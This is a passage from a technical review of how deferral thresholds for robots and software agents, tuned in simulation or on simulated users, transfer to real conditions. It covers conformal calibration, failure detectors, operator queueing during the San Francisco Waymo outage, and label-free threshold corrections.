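The mistake did little harm in BOKBO's own experiments, where the robot acted most of the time and the median unsafe share among executed movements was 2.7%. It would matter much more for a robot that defers most decisions. Dividing by the number of executed decisions wouldn't restore a guarantee, because the standard result needs a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises, and the conditional rate can go up or down.

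### How far BOKBO's threshold travels inside its simulator

Singh and colleagues changed one condition at a time and counted how often the unsafe share among executed movements stayed within 5%.

| Change after calibration | Splits within the 5% limit |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| More randomness in the policy's actions | 81% |
| Different objects | 78% |
| A different set of tasks | 79% |
| More noise added to candidate movements (0.25 instead of at most 0.20) | 34% |
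| A different VLA model, with the same risk predictor | 42% |

New objects and tasks did little harm, but a modest increase in noise broke the limit. A new policy also broke it, even though the simulated physics stayed the same. A real robot would probably differ from the simulated one in several of these ways at once.

In an appendix, the researchers call the transfer of their force limits to real robots the central open question. Their results give some reason to doubt that the limits will transfer. When they derived the limits again for a second VLA model in the same simulator, the limit for picking up butter rose from 260 to 323 newtons. The planned hardware version would also measure a different quantity, reading a force-torque sensor instead of taking the largest single constraint force in the simulator's physics calculation.

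### Where recent failure detectors get their thresholds

Like the quadcopter's warning system, several recent systems raise an alarm when a rollout seems to be going wrong. Three have been tested on physical robots.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate a VLA model's risk of failure from its internal activations. They trained the network and set its threshold on both ordinary rollouts and rollouts with deliberate changes, such as extra objects on the table or a reworded instruction.

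In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a model on successful demonstrations of surgical tasks. The model scores how unusual the current camera view is, given the preceding views and the robot's commands. They set the threshold for each task at the highest score from 19 successful rollouts.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm that goes off only if the camera view is unfamiliar and the policy's output is also uncertain, meaning that the movements it generates for the same view vary widely.

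| System | Where the threshold came from | Where the test took place |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 400 scenarios from a specified distribution, probably as text | Physical robots, same distribution |
| Karli and colleagues | Real rollouts | Real rollouts, then simulated ones with another policy |
| Singh and colleagues | Simulated decisions | Simulation only |
| Rajaprakash and colleagues | Simulated rollouts for simulated tests, real rollouts for hardware tests | Simulation and a physical arm |
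| Huang and colleagues | 19 successful rollouts of each task, on the platform used for that task | Two simulated and two physical tasks |
| Römer and colleagues | 50 successful rollouts per simulated task, 10 per physical task | Three simulated and two physical tasks |

Of the five systems after KnowNo, four set their hardware thresholds with hardware data and the fifth was tested only in simulation, so none used a simulated threshold unchanged on hardware. These papers therefore don't show whether such thresholds work on real robots, even where they report good hardware results.

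### Simulated score, real threshold

Rajaprakash and colleagues came closest to a direct test. In one experiment, they trained the risk network entirely in simulation and set its threshold on real rollouts with deliberate changes. This network detected failures better than one that used only real data for both training and setting the threshold.

The result suggests that a risk score learned in simulation can still rank real cases usefully when the cut-off is set with real-world data. Simulation also provided more training data. For π0, one of the VLA models, there were 539 simulated training rollouts and 76 real ones.

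It is less clear how good the alarms are in absolute terms. The main hardware results use the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right. With π0, the full method had an average F1 of 0.54, up from 0.41 for the older method it extends, but raising an alarm on every rollout would have scored 0.73. With a second model, π0-FAST, the full method beat the constant alarm by 0.81 to 0.77. The method's scores are averages over nine threshold settings, some very strict, so a well-chosen setting could do better.

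In the same hardware results, improving the risk score raised F1 much more than improving the threshold. Adding altered rollouts only when setting the threshold raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.45 with π0 and from 0.747 to 0.753 with π0-FAST. Adding them only when training the risk-score network raised it to 0.58 and 0.81, respectively.

### What a few real successes can buy

The surgical detector is the best evidence of what happens when each platform has its own threshold. With the camera on the robot's wrist, it caught 230 of 240 failures in the simulated tasks (96%) and 76 of 80 in the physical ones (95%). It gave two false alarms in 40 successful simulated rollouts and none in 40 successful physical ones.

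Detection was about as good on hardware as in simulation, and calibration took only 19 successes per task. The researchers caused most of the failures themselves, for instance by opening the gripper or covering the image with blood. The detector caught 99% of those failures and 88% of the ones that arose naturally. The 88% figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

A threshold set only from successes limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the alarm catches failures. Huang and colleagues also tested an alarm based on their model's uncertainty about the next observation, with a threshold set from the same 19 successes. With the wrist camera, it gave no false alarms on 80 successful rollouts but caught only 4% of the failures. A team needs to test on some failures to learn how many its alarm misses.

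Even the false-alarm rate can drift if conditions change after real-world calibration. Römer and colleagues set their thresholds to allow false alarms on 1–10% of successful rollouts, then tested on a mix of familiar and altered conditions, such as blocks of a different size. Averaged over the five tasks, their preferred version caught 91% of failures and raised an alarm on 35% of successes. They chose its threshold type, which has no formal guarantee, because it gave the best combination of accuracy and early warning on these same tasks. A version with a guarantee for familiar conditions raised an alarm on 16% of successes but caught only 72% of failures.

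This detector's accuracy, averaged over failures and successes, was higher on the physical tasks (85% for folding a rope into a pretzel shape and 96% for pushing a chair) than on the simulated ones (66–73%). Because the tasks were different, this comparison doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap.

### Why a simulator that ranks policies well can still misplace a cut-off

Simulators can predict very well which of several robot policies will do best in reality. On H2RBench, a benchmark for robot policies, the correlation between simulated and real success is 0.97. But a correlation between success rates doesn't support the conclusion that a deferral threshold from such a simulator will work in reality too.

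A constant gap between simulated and real success rates does not lower their correlation. If three policies succeed 95%, 85% and 75% of the time in simulation and 75%, 65% and 55% in reality, the correlation is a perfect 1. With the earlier penalties of 10 for an error and 1 for a question, the best policy's expected penalty for acting without asking is 0.5 in simulation, so it appears reliable enough to act alone. In reality the expected penalty is 2.5, so it would be better to ask every time unless some score can pick out the safer cases.

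Success rates are also averages over many tasks, while a threshold has to separate the tasks a single policy will probably fail from those it will probably complete. Take a hypothetical policy that succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks both in simulation and in reality. In simulation, 18 of its 20 failures are among its 20 least confident tasks. If the threshold makes the robot ask for help on those 20, only 2 of the other 80 go wrong. In reality, the failures are spread evenly across confidence levels. The robot still asks for help on 20 tasks, but only 4 of them are ones it would have failed, and 16 of the 80 unassisted tasks go wrong. The simulator predicted the success rate and the help rate exactly, but the real error rate on unassisted tasks is eight times the simulated one.

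*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* has the same limit in both its rank correlations and its comparison of failure detectors. The paper's score measures how much several copies of a policy's movement generator disagree. It detected failures with an overall accuracy eight percentage points higher than existing methods, but an engineer would still have to work out where to put the cut-off.

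## Do thresholds tuned on simulated people suit real ones?

Asking for help is worthwhile only if the helper can answer well and soon enough, so the right threshold depends on the helper as well as the robot. Most of the studies so far had no human helper or, like KnowNo, assumed one who always answers correctly.

The earlier adjustment of Chow's rule for a helper's mistakes can also cover the time the robot waits for an answer:

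threshold = 1 − (c_a + w × t + q × c_e) / c_e.

Here t is the average wait in minutes, w is the penalty per minute of waiting, and q is the share of wrong answers. The table uses the earlier penalties of 10 for an error and 1 for a question, plus a hypothetical 0.1 per minute of waiting.

| Helper | Cost of asking | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, answers at once | 1 | 90% |
| Always right, takes 20 minutes | 3 | 70% |
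| Wrong 5% of the time, takes 20 minutes | 3.5 | 65% |
| Always right and prompt, but absent one time in four, when the robot gives up at a penalty of 5 | 2.25 | 77.5% |

Simulations usually assume the helper in the first row. If the real helper matches the third row, a robot that keeps the 90% threshold will ask for help whenever it is 65–90% sure, even though acting would be better on average.

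Real helpers make mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote helper gave the car incorrect information. Companies also have to plan for helpers not answering. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody responds to one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

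### Simulated customers

Software agents face the same problem when they learn to deal with people by talking to language models that play people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much this matters on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer-service agent changes flights or handles shop orders for a customer normally played by a language model. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 language-model simulators on the same tasks with the same agent (GPT-5.2).

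Their index of similarity to people runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four cover how the customer communicates, gives out information, handles clarification and reacts to errors. The other two measure whether the agent succeeds about as often with the simulator as with people, and whether the simulator rates the agent as people do. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

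| Measure | People | Simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
| Messages that express certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) |
| Messages that change the request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o), 16.5% (CoSER-8B) |
| Agent's success rate | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |

In the clarification results, GPT-4o hedged twice as often as people, while UserLM-8B, a model trained specifically to imitate users, hedged less than half as often and sounded certain ten times as often. An agent tuned on one of these simulators could therefore end up with a different rule for when to ask than an agent tuned on the other.

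When something went wrong, people tended to push back, while simulators tended to cooperate. In one task, the agent pulled up the wrong flight booking. The person replied "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one anyway. Zhou and colleagues counted such reactions by matching words across all messages, so the percentages don't measure how customers respond to a particular error.

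Simulators also gave fuller answers than people. A person who wanted to return an air purifier gave a name and postcode in three words, couldn't identify the order when asked, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the user, finished the same task in three turns.

These differences probably explain much of why the agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. It failed 36.4% of the time with people but only 22.2% with the easiest simulator. The agent succeeded less often with simulators trained specifically to imitate users or play characters than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those simulators' trouble following the role-play instructions.

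Telling a simulator how real people behave doesn't easily make it more realistic. In a small test on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and push back. Its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, partly because it expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, compared with 6% for people on those tasks. Using more capable models may not help either, because general ability did not reliably predict similarity to people outside the GPT series.

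### Two errors that can cancel

A cut-off tuned on cooperative simulated users could be too low or too high. These users make the agent's own actions look more reliable than they are, which lowers the cut-off. They also answer questions fully and at once, which makes asking look more useful than it is and raises the cut-off.

In the earlier worked example, a score of 0.8 meant 90% accuracy in simulation and 75% in reality. Suppose also that simulated users always resolve the agent's doubt, but real users do so only 80% of the time, and that the agent errs whenever they don't. With real users, the expected loss is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 from asking and 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 from acting at a score of 0.8. The agent should still act, so the 0.8 cut-off gives the right decision at that score even though the simulation overstated both the agent's accuracy and how often users resolve its doubt.

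If the team measures the agent's real accuracy but still assumes that users answer perfectly, as the simulated ones did, it will compare 75% with a required 90% and raise the cut-off. Correcting only the agent's side of the calculation makes the rule worse, because the agent will then ask at a score of 0.8 and incur a loss of 3 instead of 2.5.

The penalty for asking is also hard to learn from simulated users. As a simulated user, GPT-5.1 rated willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher than people did on a five-point scale. A team that used such ratings to estimate how much questions annoy customers would probably set the penalty too low.

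Simulations can also count errors differently from people. τ-bench automatically checks whether the final database is as expected, but people judged 70.6% of the interactions that failed this check to be successful. They judged 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. A threshold that met an error target on the automatic check might miss the same target if customers judged the outcomes.

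Zhou and colleagues did not test a deferral threshold or measure how often users answered correctly or how long they took. Their participants were crowd workers in the United States who played customers from written instructions. The study used one agent and about three conversations per task. A remote operator has to judge an unfamiliar scene rather than say what they want. The study is a good reason to distrust a threshold tuned on simulated users, but it gives no way to calculate the right one.

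### Three seconds missing from the simulator

Simulated people can also be too fast. In *R2HandoverSim*, Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues (2026) built a simulator where a robot arm hands objects to a motionless virtual hand. They then ran four handover methods on a real arm in 600 trials with 30 participants.

| Method | Time, simulated | Time, real | Success, simulated | Success, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
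| FC-Handover | 10.4 s | 13.5 s | 59.6% | 63.3% |
| Handover-VA | 9.2 s | 12.4 s | 51.9% | 60.0% |
| Contact-Handover | 9.7 s | 13.1 s | 66.2% | 56.7% |
| Intent-Handover | 11.3 s | 14.6 s | 67.9% | 73.3% |

Real handovers took 3.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than simulated ones, an increase of about a third. Zhang and colleagues explain that the simulator timed only the robot's planning and movement, while a real person also has to look at the object, turn their wrist and close their hand. Some of the extra time may be because the real robot had to pick the object up first, while the simulated one started with it in the gripper.

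The robot in this study never asked for help, but a deferral rule can fail in the same way. If an operator takes 6 seconds to handle a request in simulation but 9 in reality, the same staff can handle only two thirds as many.

People also made up for some of the robot's mistakes. Three of the four methods succeeded more often in reality than in simulation, which the researchers attribute partly to participants adjusting their wrists to suit the object. With 150 trials per method, each real success rate has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. Still, a threshold tuned in simulation can be too cautious for real people as well as too bold.

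### Limiting errors and questions together

KnowNo has no guarantee on its help rate. Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, developed a method that limits the help rate as well as the error rate. It makes each decision in three steps:

1. A prediction model gives a probability to each thing the person might intend, such as which of five narrow hallways an oncoming driver will take.
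2. The robot keeps every intention whose probability reaches the threshold and works out the best action for each.
3. If they all lead to the same action, the robot takes it. If they lead to different actions, it asks the person what they intend.

To choose the threshold, the researchers try 2,000 values with each of five settings of the model's temperature. For each combination, they use 400 calibration scenarios to count how often the right action is missing and how often the robot would ask. They keep a combination only if both counts are so far below their limits that luck is an unlikely explanation. With an error limit of 15% and a 1% risk of wrongly passing a combination, a single combination passes if it makes at most about 40 errors (10% of the scenarios). With 99% confidence, every combination that passes satisfies both limits.

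Sometimes no combination meets both limits. In the hallway task, the number of valid combinations fell to zero as the researchers tightened the limits. This is useful to know before deployment, because the team then has to improve the predictor, accept more errors or hire more helpers.

Tasks with several steps need an extra margin, because a wrong action can lead to situations that the calibration didn't include. The method therefore adds the error limit to the calibrated help limit. With an error limit of 15%, the team has to calibrate for a help rate of 25% to guarantee that the robot will ask for help on at most 40% of tasks.

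In the simulated hallways, the new method succeeded on 86% of tasks and asked for help on 27%, while KnowNo succeeded on 87% and asked for help on 58%. The difference in help rates was smaller on hardware. In a sorting task with a real arm and a 75% success target, the new method asked for help on 87% of tasks and KnowNo on 98%. The tasks and predictors differed, so these results don't measure the sim-to-real gap, but the hallway help rate would have been a poor basis for staffing the sorting robot.

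Both limits assume that the calibration scenarios and the real ones come from the same distribution. An error and a request for help are both events, so the earlier argument about total variation distance applies to each. If the distance is 0.1, an error limit of 15% could become 25%, and a help limit of 25% could become 35%. Real people can easily cause such a shift. The simulated driver picked a hallway at random, whereas a real one might wait to see what the robot does or change their mind halfway.

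The error limit also depends on the person answering correctly. If 5% of answers are wrong, the failure rate could rise by 1.4 percentage points in the hallway task, where the robot asked 27% of the time, and by 4.4 points in the sorting task, where it asked 87% of the time.

### When every robot asks at once

Even a valid limit on the help rate doesn't guarantee that someone will be free to answer, because the limit applies to the average rate. A fleet that asks for help on 2% of decisions for 350 days a year and on 10% for the other 15 has an average help rate of 2.3%. It would meet a 3% limit but could still overwhelm its operators on those 15 days.

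In a hypothetical fleet, 1,000 robots each make 30 decisions an hour, and 14 operators take an average of one minute to handle each request for help. If the robots ask for help on 2% of decisions, they send 600 requests an hour, and the operators can handle 840. The average wait is under three seconds if requests arrive at random and handling times follow an exponential distribution.

Now something makes the whole fleet less certain, and the help rate jumps to 10%. The robots start sending 3,000 requests an hour, more than three times what the operators can handle. If each robot stops while it waits, about 290 have stopped after ten minutes and 560 after half an hour. The queue levels off only because stopped robots don't send new requests. By then, 280 robots are still working, and they send 840 requests an hour, which is as many as the operators can handle. The other 720 are stuck, and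 each request takes about 51 minutes.

The help rate has risen fivefold, but the wait for an answer has grown from about a minute to nearly an hour. To prevent this, the fleet would need more than 50 operators, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

The wait also lowers the right threshold from 90% to 39%, because 51 minutes at 0.1 per minute add 5.1 to the penalty for asking. With a fixed threshold, robots keep joining the queue when many of them would do better to act without asking. The 39% figure ignores the delay that each new request causes for other robots, so the best threshold for the whole fleet would be even lower until the queue shortens.

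Lowering the threshold isn't safe if errors are very serious. With a penalty of 1,000 for an error, the same wait lowers the threshold only from 99.9% to 99.4%. The fleet then needs more operators or fewer robots in service.

### The San Francisco power cut

A real surge of this kind occurred on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and requests from Waymo's cars spiked. The public record doesn't show how Waymo tuned its rule for when cars ask for help, so the case is evidence about capacity, not about transfer from simulation.

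Cars idled while they waited for answers, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, put the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500 in its summary of a city hearing. That figure probably counts some cars more than once, because only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area during the worst of the outage. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area and told cars to pull over, the same remedy as taking robots out of service in the example.

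Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The queue example suggests the two are hard to separate, because the cars' own rule for requesting help produced the surge that the operators couldn't handle. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis in the gridlock were blocking others, and that remote assistance may struggle to clear them in the right order if it treats each car as independent.

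In its February 2026 letter to Senator Markey, Waymo says that on an ordinary day a car may ask for advice even when it could proceed confidently, that answers take seconds on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent replies. An unnecessary question then causes almost no delay, so it makes sense to ask often. At the dark signals, the cars stopped to wait, and the same caution caused much longer delays.

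According to the letter, Waymo plans its staffing from request rates by city, time of day and expected mileage. This kind of forecast works well when cars need help for unrelated reasons, but it would probably miss the surge in requests when a power cut affects many cars at once.

Waymo does not disclose the request rate, but its other figures give an upper limit on the workload. About 70 agents are on duty at all times, which amounts to 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars make about 400,000 paid trips a week. Agents can therefore spend at most 1.8 minutes per trip on average, and less if they are sometimes idle.

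After the outage, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they would cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce requests, whereas extra staff would only clear them faster. KQED reported that the company had also improved its staffing for major incidents but would not say how many people it had added.

Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November, about 50% more than in February, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If Waymo still had only 70 agents on duty, each would cover 64 cars instead of 43. The company expects requests per mile to keep falling, which would offset some of the extra load on a normal day, but perhaps not when one event causes hundreds of cars to request help at once.

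## Can a threshold be corrected before any real labels exist?

A team often has real camera images long before it knows which of the system's decisions about them were right. It can collect images in an afternoon by photographing a mock-up or driving a robot around a building, but finding the system's errors takes measurements, failed attempts or slow checking by a person. Several methods use only the unlabelled images to try to correct a threshold tuned in simulation.

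### Calibrating on translated images

Chenni and colleagues, whose pose sets lost much of their coverage on real photographs of the satellite mock-up, also tested a correction. A satellite's pose depends on where its parts appear in the image, whatever the lighting. A rendered image can therefore take on the look of a photograph and keep its label. The method has four steps:

1. Train a translation network on rendered images and unlabelled photographs, so that it learns to give a rendering the appearance of a photograph.
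2. Translate every rendered calibration image and keep its original pose label.
3. Run the unchanged pose network on the translated images and compute the conformal scores again.
4. Set the threshold from the new scores, using the usual rank.

The two translation networks compared are CycleGAN and DUNIT. CycleGAN learns from unpaired images by requiring a second, reverse translation to recover the original. DUNIT translates objects separately from the background. Each pair of figures lists CycleGAN first.

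| Target coverage | Light | Actual coverage | Empty set | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Lightbox | 93.6%, 93.5% | 3.5%, 3.6% | 2.9%, 2.9% |
| 90% | Sunlamp | 92.9%, 92.4% | 4.2%, 4.6% | 2.9%, 3.0% |
| 80% | Lightbox | 92.8%, 92.8% | 5.0%, 5.0% | 2.2%, 2.2% |
| 80% | Sunlamp | 91.3%, 90.8% | 6.1%, 6.5% | 2.6%, 2.8% |
| 70% | Lightbox | 92.1%, 92.2% | 6.5%, 6.5% | 1.3%, 1.4% |
| 70% | Sunlamp | 87.9%, 87.5% | 9.0%, 9.2% | 3.1%, 3.3% |

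Translation cut silent failures from as many as 43.5% of images to at most 3.3%. With the earlier penalties for errors and questions, the 90% threshold from CycleGAN lowers the total penalty per 100 images from 92 on lightbox and 197 on sunlamp to about 33 on each.

However, the target no longer controls the actual coverage. A team that asked for 70% coverage on lightbox would get 92%, because most real scores are far below all of these thresholds and a few percent are above all of them. The extra coverage also makes the estimates less precise. At the 90% target, the median position error on lightbox rose from 2.6 to 11.8 centimetres, because the system averages poses drawn from much larger disks. At the 70% target, the error was 3.3 centimetres with nearly the same coverage. The 70% target was therefore the better choice here, but the team would need labelled photographs to know that.

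At the 95% target, calibrating on CycleGAN's images gave slightly too little coverage, 94.5% on lightbox and 93.7% on sunlamp, whereas calibrating on the untranslated renderings had met the target. The network and the test photographs were the same in both cases, so higher coverage means a higher threshold. Translation must therefore have raised the 90% threshold and lowered the 95% one. One possible reason is that artificial glare made the network less confident in its worst errors, which would lower their scores because the score multiplies each error by the network's confidence.

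The method assumes that translation preserves geometry. If the translator moved an antenna by a few pixels, a correct detection would count as an error, which would usually make the threshold too cautious. A more serious concern is that the translators were trained, without labels, on the same real image sets that Chenni and colleagues used for testing. A real mission might have only photographs from a ground facility and then encounter lighting that was not in the translator's training images. Without labels, nobody can measure how far the translated scores are from the real ones.

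### Improving the network without resetting the threshold

Dolgov tried two remedies that change the network but not the calibration images. The first was to train on images with randomly altered brightness, blur and glare. When the last stage of the network was also trained, this cut the average rotation error on lightbox by about 10° with each of three random seeds. On sunlamp, the error rose by 7° with one seed and fell by 15° and 3° with the other two.

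Dolgov's explanation is that the alterations imitate soft, gradual changes in light, roughly like those in lightbox, while sunlamp has hard shadows and highlights that saturate the camera. This is plausible but not settled, because with the main network frozen, the same alterations helped sunlamp more than lightbox. Removing the blur, noise and glare had no clear effect on sunlamp, where repeating one training run on different hardware changed the error by 8°.

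The second remedy used unlabelled photographs. Many image networks rescale their internal signals using averages and spreads stored during training, and harsh light can push the signals well outside the stored range. Dolgov re-estimated the averages and spreads for the network's last stage from half of each real image set and tested on the other half.

| | Average rotation error before | After | Coverage of the 90% cone after |
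|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbox | 62° | 57° | 24–40% |
| Sunlamp | 87° | 78° | 11–20% |

The error fell for every network, but coverage stayed far below 90% because the cone was still based on errors on rendered images. Its half-angle was 26–33°, so an estimate that improves from 87° off to 78° off still misses by far more than the cone allows. A better network helps the threshold only if its real errors shrink to the size of its simulated ones, or if the team resets the threshold on cases that produce errors similar to the real ones. Chenni and colleagues plan to combine translated calibration with a network adapted to real images, which would address both the size of the real errors and the choice of calibration cases.

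### Widening the sets when the model is unsure

A model's own uncertainty on the new images may show how much to loosen the threshold. Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, measured uncertainty by entropy:

h(x) = −Σ p_k log p_k.

Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one answer, and about 2 when it spreads it evenly over seven. For a 90% coverage target, their method takes the 90th percentile of entropy over the unlabelled images, called u, and keeps an answer if

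p_k × max(1, u) ≥ τ,

where τ is the probability cut-off from the original calibration. If τ is 0.2 and u is 2, the method keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.1. A stronger version squares u and would keep answers down to 0.05. The sets can never become smaller than the original ones. A further version also updates the network on the new images to make its predictions more decisive.

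The results below use the squared version and a 90% target.

| Test images | Coverage, no correction | Coverage, scaled | Coverage, scaled and updated | Average set size, first and last method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of familiar classes | 81% | 91% | 91% | 2.5, 8.7 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 50% | 72% | 80% | 3.4, 16.1 |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 3% | 27% | 30% | 3.4, 10.1 |
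| Wildlife camera images | 84% | 88% | 89% | 3.9, 5.6 |
| Satellite images | 87% | 96% | 94% | 6.2, 16.4 |

The correction worked on mild shifts but fell well short on the hardest ones. It has no coverage guarantee, because it depends on the model becoming less certain as its performance drops.

That dependence is a serious weakness for some robots. The search-and-rescue terrain classifier was about 98% confident on average but right 58% of the time. At that average confidence, fewer than a tenth of its patches can have an entropy above 1, so u would be below 1 and the method would change nothing. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a grasp will succeed, entropy never exceeds 0.69, so the method can't change anything.

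Correia and Louizos (2025) independently tested the basic version in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. On ImageNet photographs with the heaviest artificial distortions, it raised coverage from 30% to 86%. When they also changed how common each class was, coverage reached only 31%. Class frequencies are almost certain to change when a robot leaves a simulator that shows every object equally often.

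Their own method relies on being able to score every candidate answer to an unlabelled image. The true answer's score must lie between the lowest and highest of these scores. They use such limits to bound the loss of coverage, then reweight the calibration cases to minimise that bound. The best variant replaced the two extremes with the scores of a random answer and of an answer drawn from the model's own probabilities. The true score usually lies between these two, but it doesn't have to. Using 300 unlabelled images, this variant reached about 84% coverage under the heaviest distortions, with or without the change in class frequencies. Even 30 images gave a useful gain. However, the method can make coverage worse when there is little or no shift, so they recommend checking for a shift first.

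The average set from this variant contained about 266 of the 1,000 possible answers, compared with 339 when the threshold was set with the true labels. A deferral rule would ask for help with sets this large. Correcting the threshold restores the error rate by making the system ask for help more often. If the model is bad enough on real inputs, the system will ask about almost everything, even with a perfect correction.

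A team can also calibrate on the model's own answers as if they were correct. This makes the threshold too small, because the model's highest-scoring answer always seems to fit well. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026), coverage from this approach fell as the shift grew. A looser threshold recovered some of it, but the amount of loosening was calculated using the model's loss on the new data, which a team without labels wouldn't know.

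### The worst threshold of 19 simulators

Engineers using domain randomisation vary a simulator's textures, lighting, friction and other settings at random, hoping the real world will fall within the range. They mostly use it for training. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a 2017 detector that located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres after training only on randomised synthetic images. A team can also use domain randomisation for calibration, by finding the right threshold in each randomised version of the simulator and keeping the most cautious one.

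*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule for choosing one threshold from several environments. The rule computes the conformal threshold in each of m environments and takes the ⌈(m+1)(1−δ)⌉-th smallest. If a new environment is exchangeable with the old ones, this threshold reaches its target there with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the rule picks the largest of 19 thresholds but the second largest of 39, so with 39 environments a single extreme simulator would no longer determine the threshold.

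This can be applied to deferral by giving each simulated task a score equal to the robot's confidence if its action would fail, and zero if it would succeed. The robot acts when its confidence is above the threshold, so a silent failure is a task whose score is above the threshold. In a hypothetical example, a team wants silent failures on at most 3% of tasks and runs 1,000 tasks in each of 19 simulators. Eighteen of the simulators are alike, and one has a very slippery gripper.

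| Confidence | Tasks | Failures, typical simulator | Failures, slippery simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 50 | 90 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 16 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 8 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 2 | 14 |

In a typical simulator, the robot can act at 0.7 and above with 26 silent failures. In the slippery simulator, it can act only at 0.9, because including the tasks at 0.8 would raise the failures to 50. The worst-case rule therefore makes the robot ask about everything below 0.9, which doubles the help rate from 40% to 80%. The penalties below are again 10 for an error and 1 for a question.

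| Real gripper | Robot acts from | Help rate | Silent failures | Penalty per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.7 | 40% | 2.6% | 660 |
| Typical | 0.9 | 80% | 0.2% | 820 |
| Slippery | 0.7 | 40% | 11% | 1,500 |
| Slippery | 0.9 | 80% | 1.4% | 940 |

The worst-case rule lowers the average loss only if the chance of a slippery gripper is above 22%. If the penalty for an error is 100, the rule lowers the loss even with a typical gripper (1,000 against 3,000). This is consistent with *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, which concludes that randomisation, a similar form of caution, helps when the target is unknown and failure is serious, but otherwise reduces performance.

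The 95% figure assumes that the real world is a twentieth draw from the team's own generator, which it isn't. A related method in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) drops that assumption and guarantees coverage for any one of the source distributions or any mixture of them, but the guarantee doesn't extend beyond those either. A simulated range can easily miss real conditions. Dolgov's altered training images were brighter overall than either set of photographs, yet had fewer saturated pixels than the sunlamp set.

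*SPiDR* (2025) constructs a case in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality, yet a policy trained across them still breaks a safety limit. Optimisation moves the policy up to the limit, so a tiny mismatch can push it past. A deferral threshold chosen as the lowest that meets a target has the same weakness.

Unlabelled runs on the real robot can at least show that the range of simulated conditions is too narrow. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), researchers recorded ten runs of a four-legged robot under a safe default policy. They measured how much the value estimates from an ensemble of networks differed for the states the robot had visited. When the simulated load varied by up to one kilogram either way, the estimates differed by more than the limit, so the check blocked deployment. The check passed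 after they adjusted the simulation, and the new policy completed its real trials without a failure. Passing such a check means that the robot's readings resemble those from simulation, which doesn't establish that its decisions are right.

### What unlabelled images cannot reveal

Suppose a robot photographs 100 mugs in a real kitchen, and 20 have a glossy glaze. The glaze may make no difference, or it may make all 20 slip. The photographs and the robot's confidence are the same in both cases, so under any rule based on them the robot will ask for help equally often. If the rule is safe for slippery mugs, the robot will ask 20 needless questions when the glaze is harmless.

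Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, proved a general version of this for prediction sets that must cover every class. Like Afrin and Shihab's argument about probabilities, their proof compares two worlds that can't be told apart without new labels. Here, one class needs a different threshold in each world, so any label-free rule that covers every class in both must return larger sets than necessary in one of them, however many unlabelled images it has.

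The result applies when the relation between inputs and answers can change freely. An assumption that limits the change can rescue a method, so the corrections differ in how exposed they are:

| Correction | What has to be true | If the real gripper is more slippery |
|---|---|---|
| Translated images | Each scene keeps its correct answer when its appearance changes | Fails, because a translated mug keeps its simulated outcome |
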